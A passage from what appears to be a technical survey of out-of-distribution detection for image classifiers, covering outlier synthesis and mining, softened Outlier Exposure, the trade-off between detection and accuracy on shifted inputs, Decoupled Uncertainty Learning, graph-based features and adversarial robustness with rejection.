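Outliers on the boundary contribute nothing along the line between the two centres, so they halve the useful part of θ and leave the noise in other directions unchanged. With σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 3, d = 1,000 and n = 100, the error rate is about 0.8% with random outliers and 4.7% with outliers exactly on the boundary. Mining therefore harms this classifier. It can still help a neural network, because the network's training depends mostly on the inputs it has not yet separated, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

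### Generating outliers near the boundary

A pool may contain few useful outliers, so Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make their own from ID photographs. Their method, SynOOD, works as follows:

1. A language model that accepts images lists what a photograph contains apart from its main object. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing.
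2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, repaints the photograph using the list as its prompt. A moderate strength setting preserves much of the original scene.
3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier calculates the energy of the result, and the gradient of a loss based on this energy adjusts the random noise from which the generator started. Steps 2 and 3 run three times.
4. CLIP, the vision-language model, matches each new image to one of about 11,000 "negative labels", words for things outside the ID classes.
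5. Training adjusts a small layer after CLIP's image encoder and, separately, the text features of about half the negative labels.

(As printed, the loss in step 3 falls when the energy falls, which would make the image look more familiar. The description of the main object gradually disappearing suggests the opposite sign, so anyone reimplementing the method should check.)

With ImageNet as ID data, SynOOD worked best with about 50,000 synthetic images. It lowered average FPR95 over four outlier datasets to 14.27%, from 25.40% for NegLabel, which it builds on. Training in the same way on images generated directly from the negative labels gave 21.93%, so most of the improvement came from how SynOOD makes its images.

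Closeness to the boundary may not have been the reason for the gain. On another benchmark, FPR95 fell only from 74.74% to 71.68% for outliers that resemble ImageNet classes, but from 25.73% to 17.11% for more distant outliers. In the main test, nearly all the gain came from photographs of places and textures. Repainted images are mostly scenery and background, so they may simply resemble those two collections.

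The energy in step 3 cannot distinguish a photograph that no longer shows a panda from one that shows a panda in a strange style. In one published example, the generator produces an image of a cheeseburger with its components laid out separately. Some people would still call that a cheeseburger. If it is one, training on it as an outlier teaches the detector to reject a shifted input.

### Variety

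An outlier close to one part of the boundary gives a detector little information about the rest of it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) bounds a detector's error on test data by a sum of terms. Most of these concern how well the detector fits its training data and how flexible the network is. The remaining term, the distribution shift error, is the largest disagreement on test data between an ideal detector and any detector that does as well as possible on the training data.

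In the one-number example, the threshold of 6 is one of these detectors, and a new kind of outlier at 4 would rule it out. More generally, adding new kinds of outliers can only shrink the set of detectors that fit, so the highest error in that set cannot rise. Yao and colleagues conclude that greater diversity lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. Lowering the bound does not guarantee a lower error, since a detector trained on less varied outliers may happen to be good.

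The theorem also assumes that outliers never overlap with ID data, and it defines everything outside the ID region as an outlier. Under that definition, an image of a snowy car that the ID distribution could not produce is an outlier, and adding such images to the training outliers would improve the bound.

diverseMix gets more variety from a fixed collection of outliers by blending pairs of them, and it tends to give more weight to the one the network scores as more familiar. Its average FPR95 was 1.92% on CIFAR-10 and 8.51% on CIFAR-100, lower than POEM's on both. Reducing the number of training outliers while keeping all 1,000 of their categories had little effect, but reducing the number of categories with the number of outliers fixed made detection clearly worse. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, diverseMix had an FPR95 of 48.58% on distant outliers, against 54.95% for plain Outlier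 Exposure. On outliers resembling the ID classes, it was slightly worse, at 59.81% against 59.12%. Variety therefore seems to help most with outliers that are far from the boundary.

### How hard to push

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that Outlier Exposure is too strict in training the network to give every class equal probability on outliers. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and equal probabilities erase that relation. AOE instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction, computed by dividing the logits by a temperature T that is learned during training. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are (4, 1, 0), the predicted probability of "truck" is 94%. With T = 4, the target is 54%, compared with 33% under Outlier Exposure.

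Their theoretical argument concerns a "separability margin" Δ, the average of the largest softmax probability on ID data minus its average on outliers. For each input, let m be the largest logit minus the second largest. Write μ_in for the average of m on ID data, and μ_out and v² for its average and variance on outliers. With K classes and a = (K − 1) · exp(−μ_out), the theorem states that

Δ ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−μ_in)) − 1/(1 + a) − a · v² / (2(1 + a)²) + R

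The proof starts from the fact that the largest probability lies between 1/(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m)) and 1/(1 + exp(−m)). It uses the upper limit for ID data and, for outliers, approximates the lower limit around μ_out. It assumes that μ_out is at most log(K − 1), or about 2.2 for ten classes. R collects the approximation errors, which the theorem does not bound.

Wan and colleagues read this as a trade-off. Moderate pressure on the outliers lowers μ_out and widens the margin, while excessive pressure narrows it through the term with v². The formula does not support the second half of that reading. With K = 10, μ_in = 5 and v² = 1, and leaving out R, it gives:

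| μ_out | Term with v² | Bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The bound keeps rising as the pressure increases, and the term that should reverse the trend gets smaller. The same holds for any fixed variance within the range the proof assumes. In any case, an upper bound on Δ does not determine whether Δ grows or shrinks.

The experiments give the idea some support. This table compares the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure with that of the version of AOE that learns T and the network's weights together. "Near" outliers resemble the ID classes more than "far" ones do.

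| ID data | Near, Outlier Exposure | Near, AOE | Far, Outlier Exposure | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Softer targets helped in every case, but only slightly for near outliers. The evidence for an ideal amount of softening is weaker. On CIFAR-10, fixed temperatures of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 gave FPR95 values of 14.0%, 11.4% and 13.9% on far outliers, but repeated runs at one setting typically differed by about a percentage point.

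AOE might also do less damage when shifted inputs end up among the training outliers. If a snowy truck were mistaken for an outlier, its AOE target would still give "truck" the highest probability, whereas Outlier Exposure would train the model to give every class the same probability. Wan and colleagues do not test this.

### Where the two approaches conflict

In the one-number example, suppose that training places the boundary halfway between the ID data and the nearest training outlier.

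| Nearest training outlier | Boundary | Snowy car at 1.5 | Deer at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | accepted | accepted |
| 4 | 2.5 | accepted | rejected |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | rejected | rejected |

Moving the nearest outlier from 10 to 4 improves detection and costs nothing, but moving it to 1.8 loses the snowy car. If the nearest training outlier is at distance s from the ID data, the halfway boundary accepts shifted inputs at distance δ and rejects test outliers at distance r when

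2δ < s < 2r

This is the earlier condition on δ and r, with s/2 in place of |η|/L. When the test data contain no covariate shift, there is no lower limit, and close outliers can only help, as long as the boundary leaves room for new ID data. The conflict arises when mining finds outliers closer than 2δ, and nothing prevents a method that always looks for the closest outliers from doing this.

An energy gap does not prevent this. POEM uses the two energy limits from energy-bounded learning, apparently −25 for ID data and −7 for outliers, although the paper prints them the other way round. To span this gap of 18, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 2 if the nearest outlier is 9 away from the ID data, and at least 20 if it is 0.9 away.

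None of the five papers includes accuracy on shifted ID data in its main results. ATOM, POEM, diverseMix and AOE give figures or statements about accuracy on ordinary ID data, and SynOOD gives only detection results. Chen and colleagues come closest to a test under shift. They made 75 corrupted versions of each outlier, using noise, blur and other changes, and kept the version that the detector scored as most like ID data. ATOM's FPR95 on these was 25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56% for Outlier Exposure. But they did not corrupt the ID photographs in this test, so a detector that rejected every corrupted image, whatever it showed, would have scored perfectly.

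However, near outliers need not differ from the training data in the same way as shifted inputs. A photograph of a snowy road with the car painted out is close to a photograph of a snowy car, but training on it as an outlier links rejection to the missing car. If the training data also included snowy cars labelled "car", the network would have a reason to ignore the snow. SynOOD's repainting could produce such outliers, but Li, Jiang and colleagues start from ordinary ImageNet photographs and do not pair the repainted images with shifted photographs.

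## Does better detection have to cost accuracy on shifted inputs?

Outliers that lie close to the training data may also lie close to shifted data. In heavy snow, a brown shape could be a car or a deer, even if nobody would confuse the two in sunshine. The shifted data then overlap with the semantic outliers, even though the ID data do not.

Within this overlap, a detector has to accept both shifted data and outliers or reject both. The inequality for ID data and outliers also holds when shifted data replaces ID data. Whatever the training method, the share of shifted data rejected plus the share of outliers accepted can't be less than the overlap.

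Accuracy on shifted inputs is separate from detection, since a system could reject an image as out-of-distribution and still label it "car". Whether better detection has to lower that accuracy therefore depends on how the detector and the classifier share the network's outputs.

### A lower bound on the loss

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that many detectors owe their good results to a hidden loss of accuracy on shifted data. They call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and support it with a theorem about detectors that reject an input when its largest softmax probability is low. With K classes, the theorem states that

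shifted loss ≥ C − average over outliers of √(2 · (detection loss − log K)) − 2d

The terms are:

- The shifted loss is the average cross-entropy on shifted data.
- The detection loss is the one that Outlier Exposure minimises on outliers, minus the average over the K classes of log p(class k). Its lowest value is log K, which it reaches when every class has the same probability.
- The disparity discrepancy d compares shifted data with outliers. Take any two networks that training could produce, and measure how far apart their predicted probabilities are on average, first on the shifted data and then on the outliers. The most by which the first average can exceed the second is d. The distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it lies between 0 and 1.
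- C does not depend on the trained network. If every shifted photograph has one right label, and the possible networks include one that always gives every class equal probability, C is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes.

As the detection loss falls towards log K, the square root shrinks and the lower bound on the shifted loss rises. The proof has three steps:

1. A low detection loss means that the predictions on outliers are close to uniform, that is, to equal probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits how far away they can be.
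2. Compare the trained network with one that always predicts equal probabilities. The two nearly agree on outliers, so by the definition of d, their average distance on shifted data can be larger by at most d.
3. A nearly uniform prediction gives the right class little probability, which makes the cross-entropy high.

Naiknaware and Sekeh later extended the theorem in their work on T-QPM.

### When the bound says nothing

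Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound restricts it only if the right-hand side is positive. With ten classes and the lowest possible detection loss, the right-hand side is 0.8 − 2d, which is positive only if d is below 0.4.

For networks flexible enough to represent any function, d equals one minus the overlap between shifted data and outliers, because two such networks can agree wherever outliers are more common than shifted data and disagree completely everywhere else. The published bound therefore requires an overlap of more than 60%.

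A different last step gives a tighter bound. The probability of the right class is at most 1/K plus the distance between the prediction and the uniform one. If t is the average of that distance over outliers, and the possible networks again include the uniform one, then

shifted loss ≥ −log(1/K + t + d)

This version is a short calculation and not a published result. With ten classes and t = 0, the two bounds are:

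| d | Overlap, for fully flexible networks | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −1.00 | 0 |

Even the tighter bound restricts nothing once the overlap is below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is small in practice because outliers are very diverse and some closely resemble ID and shifted data, and they show several pairs of similar photographs. But d depends on averages over whole distributions, so a few similar pairs do not make it small. In their main experiments, the shifted data are noisy CIFAR photographs and the outliers include house numbers and textures. People can easily tell these from animals and vehicles, so the overlap between the inputs is probably close to zero.

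The bound could still matter for a network with fixed features, since those can overlap even when the photographs do not.

The theorem also limits cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose a classifier always gives the right class a probability of 19% and each of the other nine 9%. Its cross-entropy is 1.66, far above the published bound, yet it labels every input correctly. Nearly uniform predictions make mistakes more likely, since a small disturbance can change which class comes first, but the theorem does not prove that mistakes follow.

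Anthony and colleagues argue that where shifted data and outliers do overlap, a high loss may be appropriate, because the shift may have hidden the evidence needed for a decision.

### How energy training flattens predictions

Energy detectors don't require equal probabilities, because the energy can rise while the probabilities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to equalise the probabilities anyway. When an outlier's energy is below m_out, the gradient of the penalty pushes each logit down in proportion to

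p(class k) · (m_out − E)

The class with the highest probability therefore gets the strongest push. For the logits (6, 1, 0), the push on the first logit is about 150 times as strong as the push on the second.

How much this matters depends on where the pushing stops. If the three logits could move independently in very small steps, the probabilities would change as follows:

| Energy reached | Probabilities of the three classes |
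|---|---|
| −6.01 (start) | 99%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
| −5 | 98%, 2%, 0.7% |
| 0 | 38%, 34%, 28% |

The prediction stays confident with a limit at −5 but is nearly uniform with a limit at zero, where WOODS and SCONE put their boundary. In a real network, the logits share most of their weights and cannot move independently, so the table shows only the tendency.

Zhang and colleagues used entropy to measure how flat the predictions on noisy photographs became. Entropy is zero for a fully confident prediction and 2.30 for equal probabilities over ten classes. Energy-bounded learning raised the average entropy on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 1.05 when the training outliers came from ImageNet-RC, a shrunken copy of ImageNet. With outliers from TIN-597, a collection from the OpenOOD benchmark, it rose only to 0.14. Accuracy on the shifted inputs still fell by almost four points with TIN-597, so flatter predictions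 can't fully explain the drop.

### The trade-off in experiments

To measure the trade-off directly, Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC as outliers and varied the weight of the energy penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Error on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

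The trade-off between detection and accuracy varies greatly with the weight. The smallest weight cuts FPR95 by almost six points without changing the error, while the last step, from 0.01 to 0.1, cuts FPR95 by two points and adds eight points of error. Outlier Exposure shows the same pattern. Its smallest weight reduces FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and adds four points of error. Increasing that weight a thousandfold reduces FPR95 by less than three more points and adds another five points of error. An engineer who cares about shifted data could use a small weight to get most of the improvement in detection with a fairly small increase in error.

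The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes SCONE. Each cell in the table below gives shifted accuracy and then FPR95, both in per cent. Ordinary training uses the energy score. ImageNet-200 contains 200 ImageNet classes, and the other 800 are used as training outliers.

| ID data, training outliers | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Energy-bounded | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 87.35 / 32.45 | 72.57 / 6.63 | 79.03 / 3.61 | 78.80 / 7.02 |
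| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.35 / 32.45 | 80.51 / 11.60 | 83.67 / 19.36 | 84.68 / 8.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 55.95 / 67.42 | 45.48 / 22.29 | 48.14 / 13.47 | 56.73 / 47.60 |
| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 55.95 / 67.42 | 46.25 / 26.88 | 50.00 / 26.87 | 52.70 / 35.60 |
| ImageNet-200, the other 800 classes | 74.84 / 51.94 | 74.75 / 53.62 | 73.31 / 59.73 | 74.91 / 52.52 |

In the first row, SCONE loses more than eight points of accuracy on shifted data. In the third, its shifted accuracy is slightly higher than that of ordinary training and its FPR95 is 20 points lower, although repeated runs varied by nearly five points in accuracy and 15 in FPR95. On ImageNet-200, SCONE matches ordinary training in shifted accuracy but is no better at detection, so that row is not evidence against a trade-off.

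The loss also depends on the type of corruption. With CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC, SCONE's error on photographs seen through frosted glass was 77%, compared with 42% for ordinary training. In fog the two were almost equal, and on photographs with reduced contrast SCONE was slightly better. Over 15 corruptions, the average error was 29.6% for SCONE and 23.6% for ordinary training. (One summary table in the paper puts CIFAR-100 error rates next to CIFAR-10 detection results, so readers should use the separate tables.)

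### Why this is a different test of SCONE

These results do not contradict those of Bai and colleagues, because SCONE was designed for wild data that contain shifted photographs. Zhang and colleagues gave it only auxiliary outliers, because most other methods have no access to shifted data. They also trained it for 10 epochs instead of 100 and set the margin to 1, whereas Bai and colleagues used negative values.

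Bai and colleagues found that SCONE and WOODS had nearly the same accuracy on shifted inputs when the mixture contained no shifted data. The re-test gave a similar result. In the same setting, WOODS reached 80.14% and SCONE reached 78.80%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The two experiments differ in that neither method fell below ordinary training when Bai and colleagues left shifted data out. The choice of outliers may explain this. Bai and colleagues used house numbers, whereas ImageNet-RC covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including many breeds of dog and several kinds of truck and ship. Dogs, trucks and ships are also CIFAR-10 classes, so unless someone removed those pictures, training pushed the network to reject known classes photographed in another style, and we would expect lower accuracy on shifted data.

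The comparison with Temp-SCONE, discussed earlier, does include shifted data. Naiknaware and colleagues base one version of its penalty on average confidence. Oddly, this version penalises falling confidence on ID data but rising confidence on shifted data. It therefore discourages higher confidence on images of cars in snow, even when the network labels them correctly.

### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

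Zhang and colleagues propose to avoid the trade-off by giving the detector a quantity that can change while the class probabilities stay the same. Their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), uses a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. For each input, the network produces a positive number αₖ for each class k. The sum of these numbers is called the strength, and the predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the strength.

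The numbers (60, 30, 10) and (6, 3, 1) both give predicted probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the first set has a strength of 100 and the second a strength of 10. With the lower strength, the Dirichlet distribution spreads over a wider range of possible probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty and usually measure it with differential entropy, which is −3.8 for the first set and −1.9 for the second. A detector can therefore accept an input that produces the first set and reject one that produces the second, although the classifier predicts the same probabilities for both.

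When Li and colleagues criticise detectors that use logits, they also distinguish uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any known class.

DUL training proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a classifier trained on ID data and keep an unchanged copy.
2. For each training outlier, use the copy to calculate the original distributional uncertainty h₀ and the original class probabilities p₀.
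3. Calculate the current values h and p, and add a penalty if h is less than h₀ + m, where m is the required increase.
4. Add a second penalty if p has moved away from p₀.
5. Adjust the network to reduce both penalties together with the classification loss on ID data.

The full objective is

cross-entropy on ID data + λ · average over outliers of max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · average over outliers of KL(p‖p₀)

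The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On CIFAR-10, λ was 0.3 and γ was 2.

This idea is closely related to energy. If αₖ = exp(fₖ), the class probabilities are the usual softmax probabilities and the strength is exp(−E). Reducing the strength while holding the probabilities fixed then means subtracting the same constant from every logit. DUL used almost exactly this setup in the ImageNet experiments, setting negative logits to zero first and using the strength itself to measure uncertainty. DUL can therefore raise the energy without changing the predicted labels by shifting all the logits together.

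### What holding the predictions fixed achieves

The clearest evidence comes from adding DUL's second penalty, the one that holds the class probabilities fixed, to older methods. The ID data are CIFAR-10 and the training outliers ImageNet-RC:

| Method | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Outlier Exposure with fixed probabilities | 87.41% | 29.56% |
| Energy-bounded learning | 79.03% | 3.61% |
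| Energy-bounded learning with fixed probabilities | 87.45% | 6.17% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Both older methods recover the accuracy of ordinary training. Outlier Exposure loses most of its detection ability, because it can mark an outlier only by giving it equal class probabilities. With energy-bounded learning, FPR95 worsens by less than three points. These results fit the reasoning behind the theorem but also show its limits, since the conflict is severe for detectors that rely on softmax probabilities and mild for those that rely on energy.

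In the other four settings, DUL also did about as well as ordinary training, or better, on shifted data. Its FPR95 was 6.87%, 12.49%, 23.32% and 49.14%, in the order of the earlier table. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, its average error over the 15 corruptions was 23.7%, almost the same as with ordinary training. DUL isn't always the best detector, since POEM had a lower FPR95 in the first setting (3.32%), though its shifted accuracy was only 78.89%. On ImageNet-200, DUL improved on the plain energy score by less than three points.

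The published results do not show whether DUL accepts shifted photographs. Its average distributional uncertainty on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from −21.2 with no noise to −14.6 at the strongest noise level tested. Since the detector rejects inputs with high distributional uncertainty, it may reject many noisy photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and those labels would then go unused.

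DUL is also designed to leave outliers' class probabilities unchanged. If the original classifier gave a deer a 99% probability of being a bicycle, that figure should stay at 99%, so any other part of the system that uses the probabilities without the detector's output will get a confident wrong answer.

No one appears to have published a rebuttal of the theorem or independently re-tested DUL. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also claim in *ΔEnergy* that one objective can improve both tasks for vision-language models. To score an image, they take its match scores with the class descriptions, reduce the highest to a low value, and measure how much the energy changes. If the match scores are (6, 1, 0) and the highest drops to 0, the energy rises by 4.5. If they are (2, 1.9, 1.8), it rises by only 0.4, because no match stood out.

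Fine-tuning then maximises a lower bound on this change. Zhu and colleagues prove that doing so improves detection and makes the curvature of the loss similar across image styles. They treat similar curvature as a strong indicator of generalisation, but it does not guarantee accuracy.

### Links by class and links by style

DUL changes the outputs that the detector uses. In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li instead look for features that group shifted data with their class and separate both from outliers.

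Wang and Li's theory treats images as points in a graph. Two images are strongly linked if random changes such as cropping, blurring and recolouring often produce both from the same photograph. Labels add further links between ID images of the same class. Training gives linked images similar features and pushes the features of other images apart. They prove that minimising their loss is equivalent to finding the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised matrix of links. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every image, and these numbers, suitably scaled, become the features.

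They illustrate this with five images. The ID data are a sketch of an angel and a sketch of a tiger. The shifted data are paintings of an angel and a tiger, and the outlier is a panda in a third style. Let a be the chance that a random change leads to the same class in another style, and b the chance that it leads to another class in the same style. Both are small and relative to the chance of staying in the same class and style. The chance of changing both at once is negligible. The four leading eigenvectors are then approximately:

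| What the eigenvector does | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Groups the angels and tigers together | 1 |
| Marks the panda | 1 |
| Separates angels from tigers | 1 − 4b |
| Separates sketches from paintings | 1 − 4.5a |

A network with three features keeps the eigenvectors with the three largest eigenvalues. It always keeps the first two, and it keeps the one that separates the classes if 4b < 4.5a, or

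b < (9/8) · a

This means links within a class must be at least nearly as strong as links within a style. The painted angel then gets features like those of the sketched angel, and a linear classifier trained only on sketches labels both paintings correctly. If b is larger, the network keeps the difference between sketches and paintings instead. The two sketches have identical features, so the classifier can't tell angels from tigers even in its training data.

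Without labels, the condition would be b < a, so labels make it only slightly easier to meet in this example. They also increase the distance between the ID data and the panda.

The panda stays apart in both cases. If a and b are very small and the condition holds, its squared distance from the ID sketches is about twice the squared distance between the two sketches. But this separation depends on assuming that the panda has almost no links to the other images. The condition on a and b also depends on the network having only three features. With four, it would keep both distinctions and could classify the paintings correctly even if b were larger.

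### Outliers in the same style as the shifted data

On a snowy road, the deer will be in snow as well. Wang and Li cover this case by making the panda a painting too, and prove that the classifier then labels the other two painted animals correctly for any positive a and b. This happens because the second eigenvector now separates styles as well as marking the panda, so the third can separate the classes.

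This arrangement may be worse for deciding what to accept. With a = b = 0.05, the second feature is about −0.75 for the sketches, 0.54 for the painted angel and tiger, and 1.78 for the painted panda, so the shifted images lie roughly halfway between the ID data and the outlier. The theory's measure of separation compares only ID data with outliers, so it does not reflect this problem. Even by that measure, sharing a style helps detection for some values of a and b and harms it for others.

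An experiment with five known and five unknown CIFAR-10 classes supports the result about labels. Accuracy on shifted inputs was 88.2% when the outliers were noisy photographs of the unknown classes, and 80.1% to 86.8% when they came from other collections. Wang and Li give no detection results for this experiment.

### Results of the graph method

For the main experiments, Wang and Li trained the same type of network as Bai and colleagues for 1,000 epochs with the graph-based loss, then for 20 epochs with labels. Their detector uses the distance to an input's nearest neighbours in feature space instead of the energy. The wild data had the same proportions as in SCONE's main experiments:

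| Outliers | Shifted accuracy, SCONE | Shifted accuracy, graph | FPR95, SCONE | FPR95, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.69% | 86.62% | 10.86% | 0.13% |
| LSUN-C | 84.58% | 85.88% | 10.23% | 1.76% |
| Textures | 85.56% | 81.40% | 37.15% | 12.05% |
| Places365 | 85.21% | 87.04% | 37.56% | 40.97% |
| LSUN-R | 80.31% | 79.38% | 0.87% | 0.06% |
| Average | 84.07% | 84.06% | 19.33% | 10.99% |

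The graph method's average FPR95 is 8.34 points lower than SCONE's, and its average shifted accuracy is the same. Most of the gain in detection comes from Textures, where its shifted accuracy is four points lower than SCONE's. Its detection is worse on Places365, and its ID accuracy is about 1.6 points lower on average. Compared with WOODS, it detects outliers better on average and its shifted accuracy is 15 points higher. On these data, a good detector can therefore still classify noisy photographs accurately, at least when unlabelled noisy photographs are available for training.

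On ImageNet-100, with plants as outliers, the graph method raised accuracy on shifted inputs from SCONE's 65.3% to 72.6% and lowered FPR95 from 27.1% to 21.0%. WOODS still detected outliers better than the graph method, but its accuracy on shifted inputs was much lower.

Changing the weights in the graph-based loss also gave a different pattern from the sweep by Zhang and colleagues. With Textures as the outliers, the two settings that gave labels the least weight had FPR95s of 46% and 52% and shifted accuracies of 61% and 70%. Wang and Li chose their setting using only accuracy on ID validation data, and it had an FPR95 of 12% and a shifted accuracy of 81%. Detection and shifted accuracy improved together because poor features had harmed both.

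A trade-off reappeared on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, where the outliers share the style of the shifted data. The graph method's average FPR95 was 11.3 points lower than that of Anna, a leading method for this kind of test, but it often labelled known objects less accurately. For example, when the labelled images were artistic and the shifted ones were clip art, the graph method's accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 61.4% for Anna, and its FPR95 was 14.1%, compared with 21.3%.

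## Adversarial inputs and the gap before rejection

The shifts so far have been accidental changes in weather, noise or style, but an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the system fail. Researchers limit its size to ε, measured as either the Euclidean length of the whole change or the largest change to any one pixel value. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit on the change to each value is 8/255, or about 0.031.

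High accuracy on photographs with random noise is weak evidence that a network resists attack, because an attacker can choose the change that affects the score most. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. A change of a given Euclidean length has the most effect when it points along the weights, and typically about √n times less in a random direction. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so random noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the worst-case change to have a similar effect. A network's score is not a weighted sum, but over short distances it often behaves roughly like one.

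Bai and colleagues tested SCONE only on the first kind of shift, using artificial corruptions and the changes of style in PACS. Proposition 3.1 also covers the worst case, since it holds whatever caused the shift. But its δ is a distance between features, and a change to the pixels with a small ε can still produce a large δ.

### Forcing a false rejection

An attacker can try to make the system label a car as a truck, but it may be easier to make the system reject the car. Many studies count only the mislabelling as a failure. They treat rejecting any perturbed input as correct, as long as the system accepts and correctly labels the original.

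Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejecting an input can cause problems too. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. Their example is CCAT, an earlier method that rejects inputs when the classifier has low confidence. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unperturbed images. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it still scored 75.50% on the usual measure. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected some version that differed by no more than 0.02 per pixel, or about five of the 255 steps in brightness.

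The rejection region therefore almost touches the data, much as in WOODS. The usual measure does not penalise this, because it requires the system to accept the original input but not the inputs around it.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs at most doubles the perturbation size ε that a classifier can withstand, although noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than labelling it correctly.

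Suppose that a detector labels an input x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of the input for another input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

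This classifier correctly labels every input z within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the label is right because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The input it finds may not be x, but it is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is right.

Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. A code that can detect up to a certain number of errors can correct up to half that many, because with that few errors the nearest valid message is still the original one.

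The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is correct within ε/2 of x can be turned into a detector that rejects an input z if any input within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z. Suppose the detector accepted some z within ε of x with a wrong label. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to the midpoint between x and z, which is within ε/2 of x, contradicting the assumption. (Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs such a midpoint to exist, which it does for the usual distances between images if pixel values can vary continuously.) The detector may reject some unperturbed inputs that the classifier labels correctly, because they are too close to another class.

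The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can move by up to four brightness steps in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ versions to check. Gradients can guide the search but do not guarantee that it will find an accepted version.

### What the reduction implied for published detectors

The construction needs no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr considers this important because a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples, can already reach 100% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training photographs, but the network makes errors on new photographs.

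Extra computing time alone is therefore unlikely to produce a much better classifier. If a detector's published results imply such a classifier, either its inventors have made an unrecognised breakthrough or the results are wrong. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of at least 75% against changes of Euclidean length 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that length, where the best known classifier reached 30%. In a few cases the implied improvement was slight, such as 7% compared with 5%.

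Most of these studies tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks. In one case no defence could have worked, because the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof for each input, closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When the limits were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

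Unlabelled inputs from deployment, which WOODS and SCONE also use, may partly make up for the shortage of data. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which a model adapts to the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. Earlier work had found mixed benefits from each, but the combination improved robustness in the paper's experiments.

### Requiring a gap

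Chen and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on ATOM, propose a standard that depends on the size of the change. The system should accept and correctly label inputs with small perturbations, but it may reject those with larger ones. They call this stratified rejection. For a number α between 0 and 1, the system fails on an input x if either of these is true:

- It rejects or mislabels some input within αε of x.
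- It accepts some input within ε of x and gives it a wrong label.

With α = 0 this is Tramèr's standard, and with α = 1 rejection never helps. For α between 0 and 1, a gap of width αε must separate the data from the rejection region.

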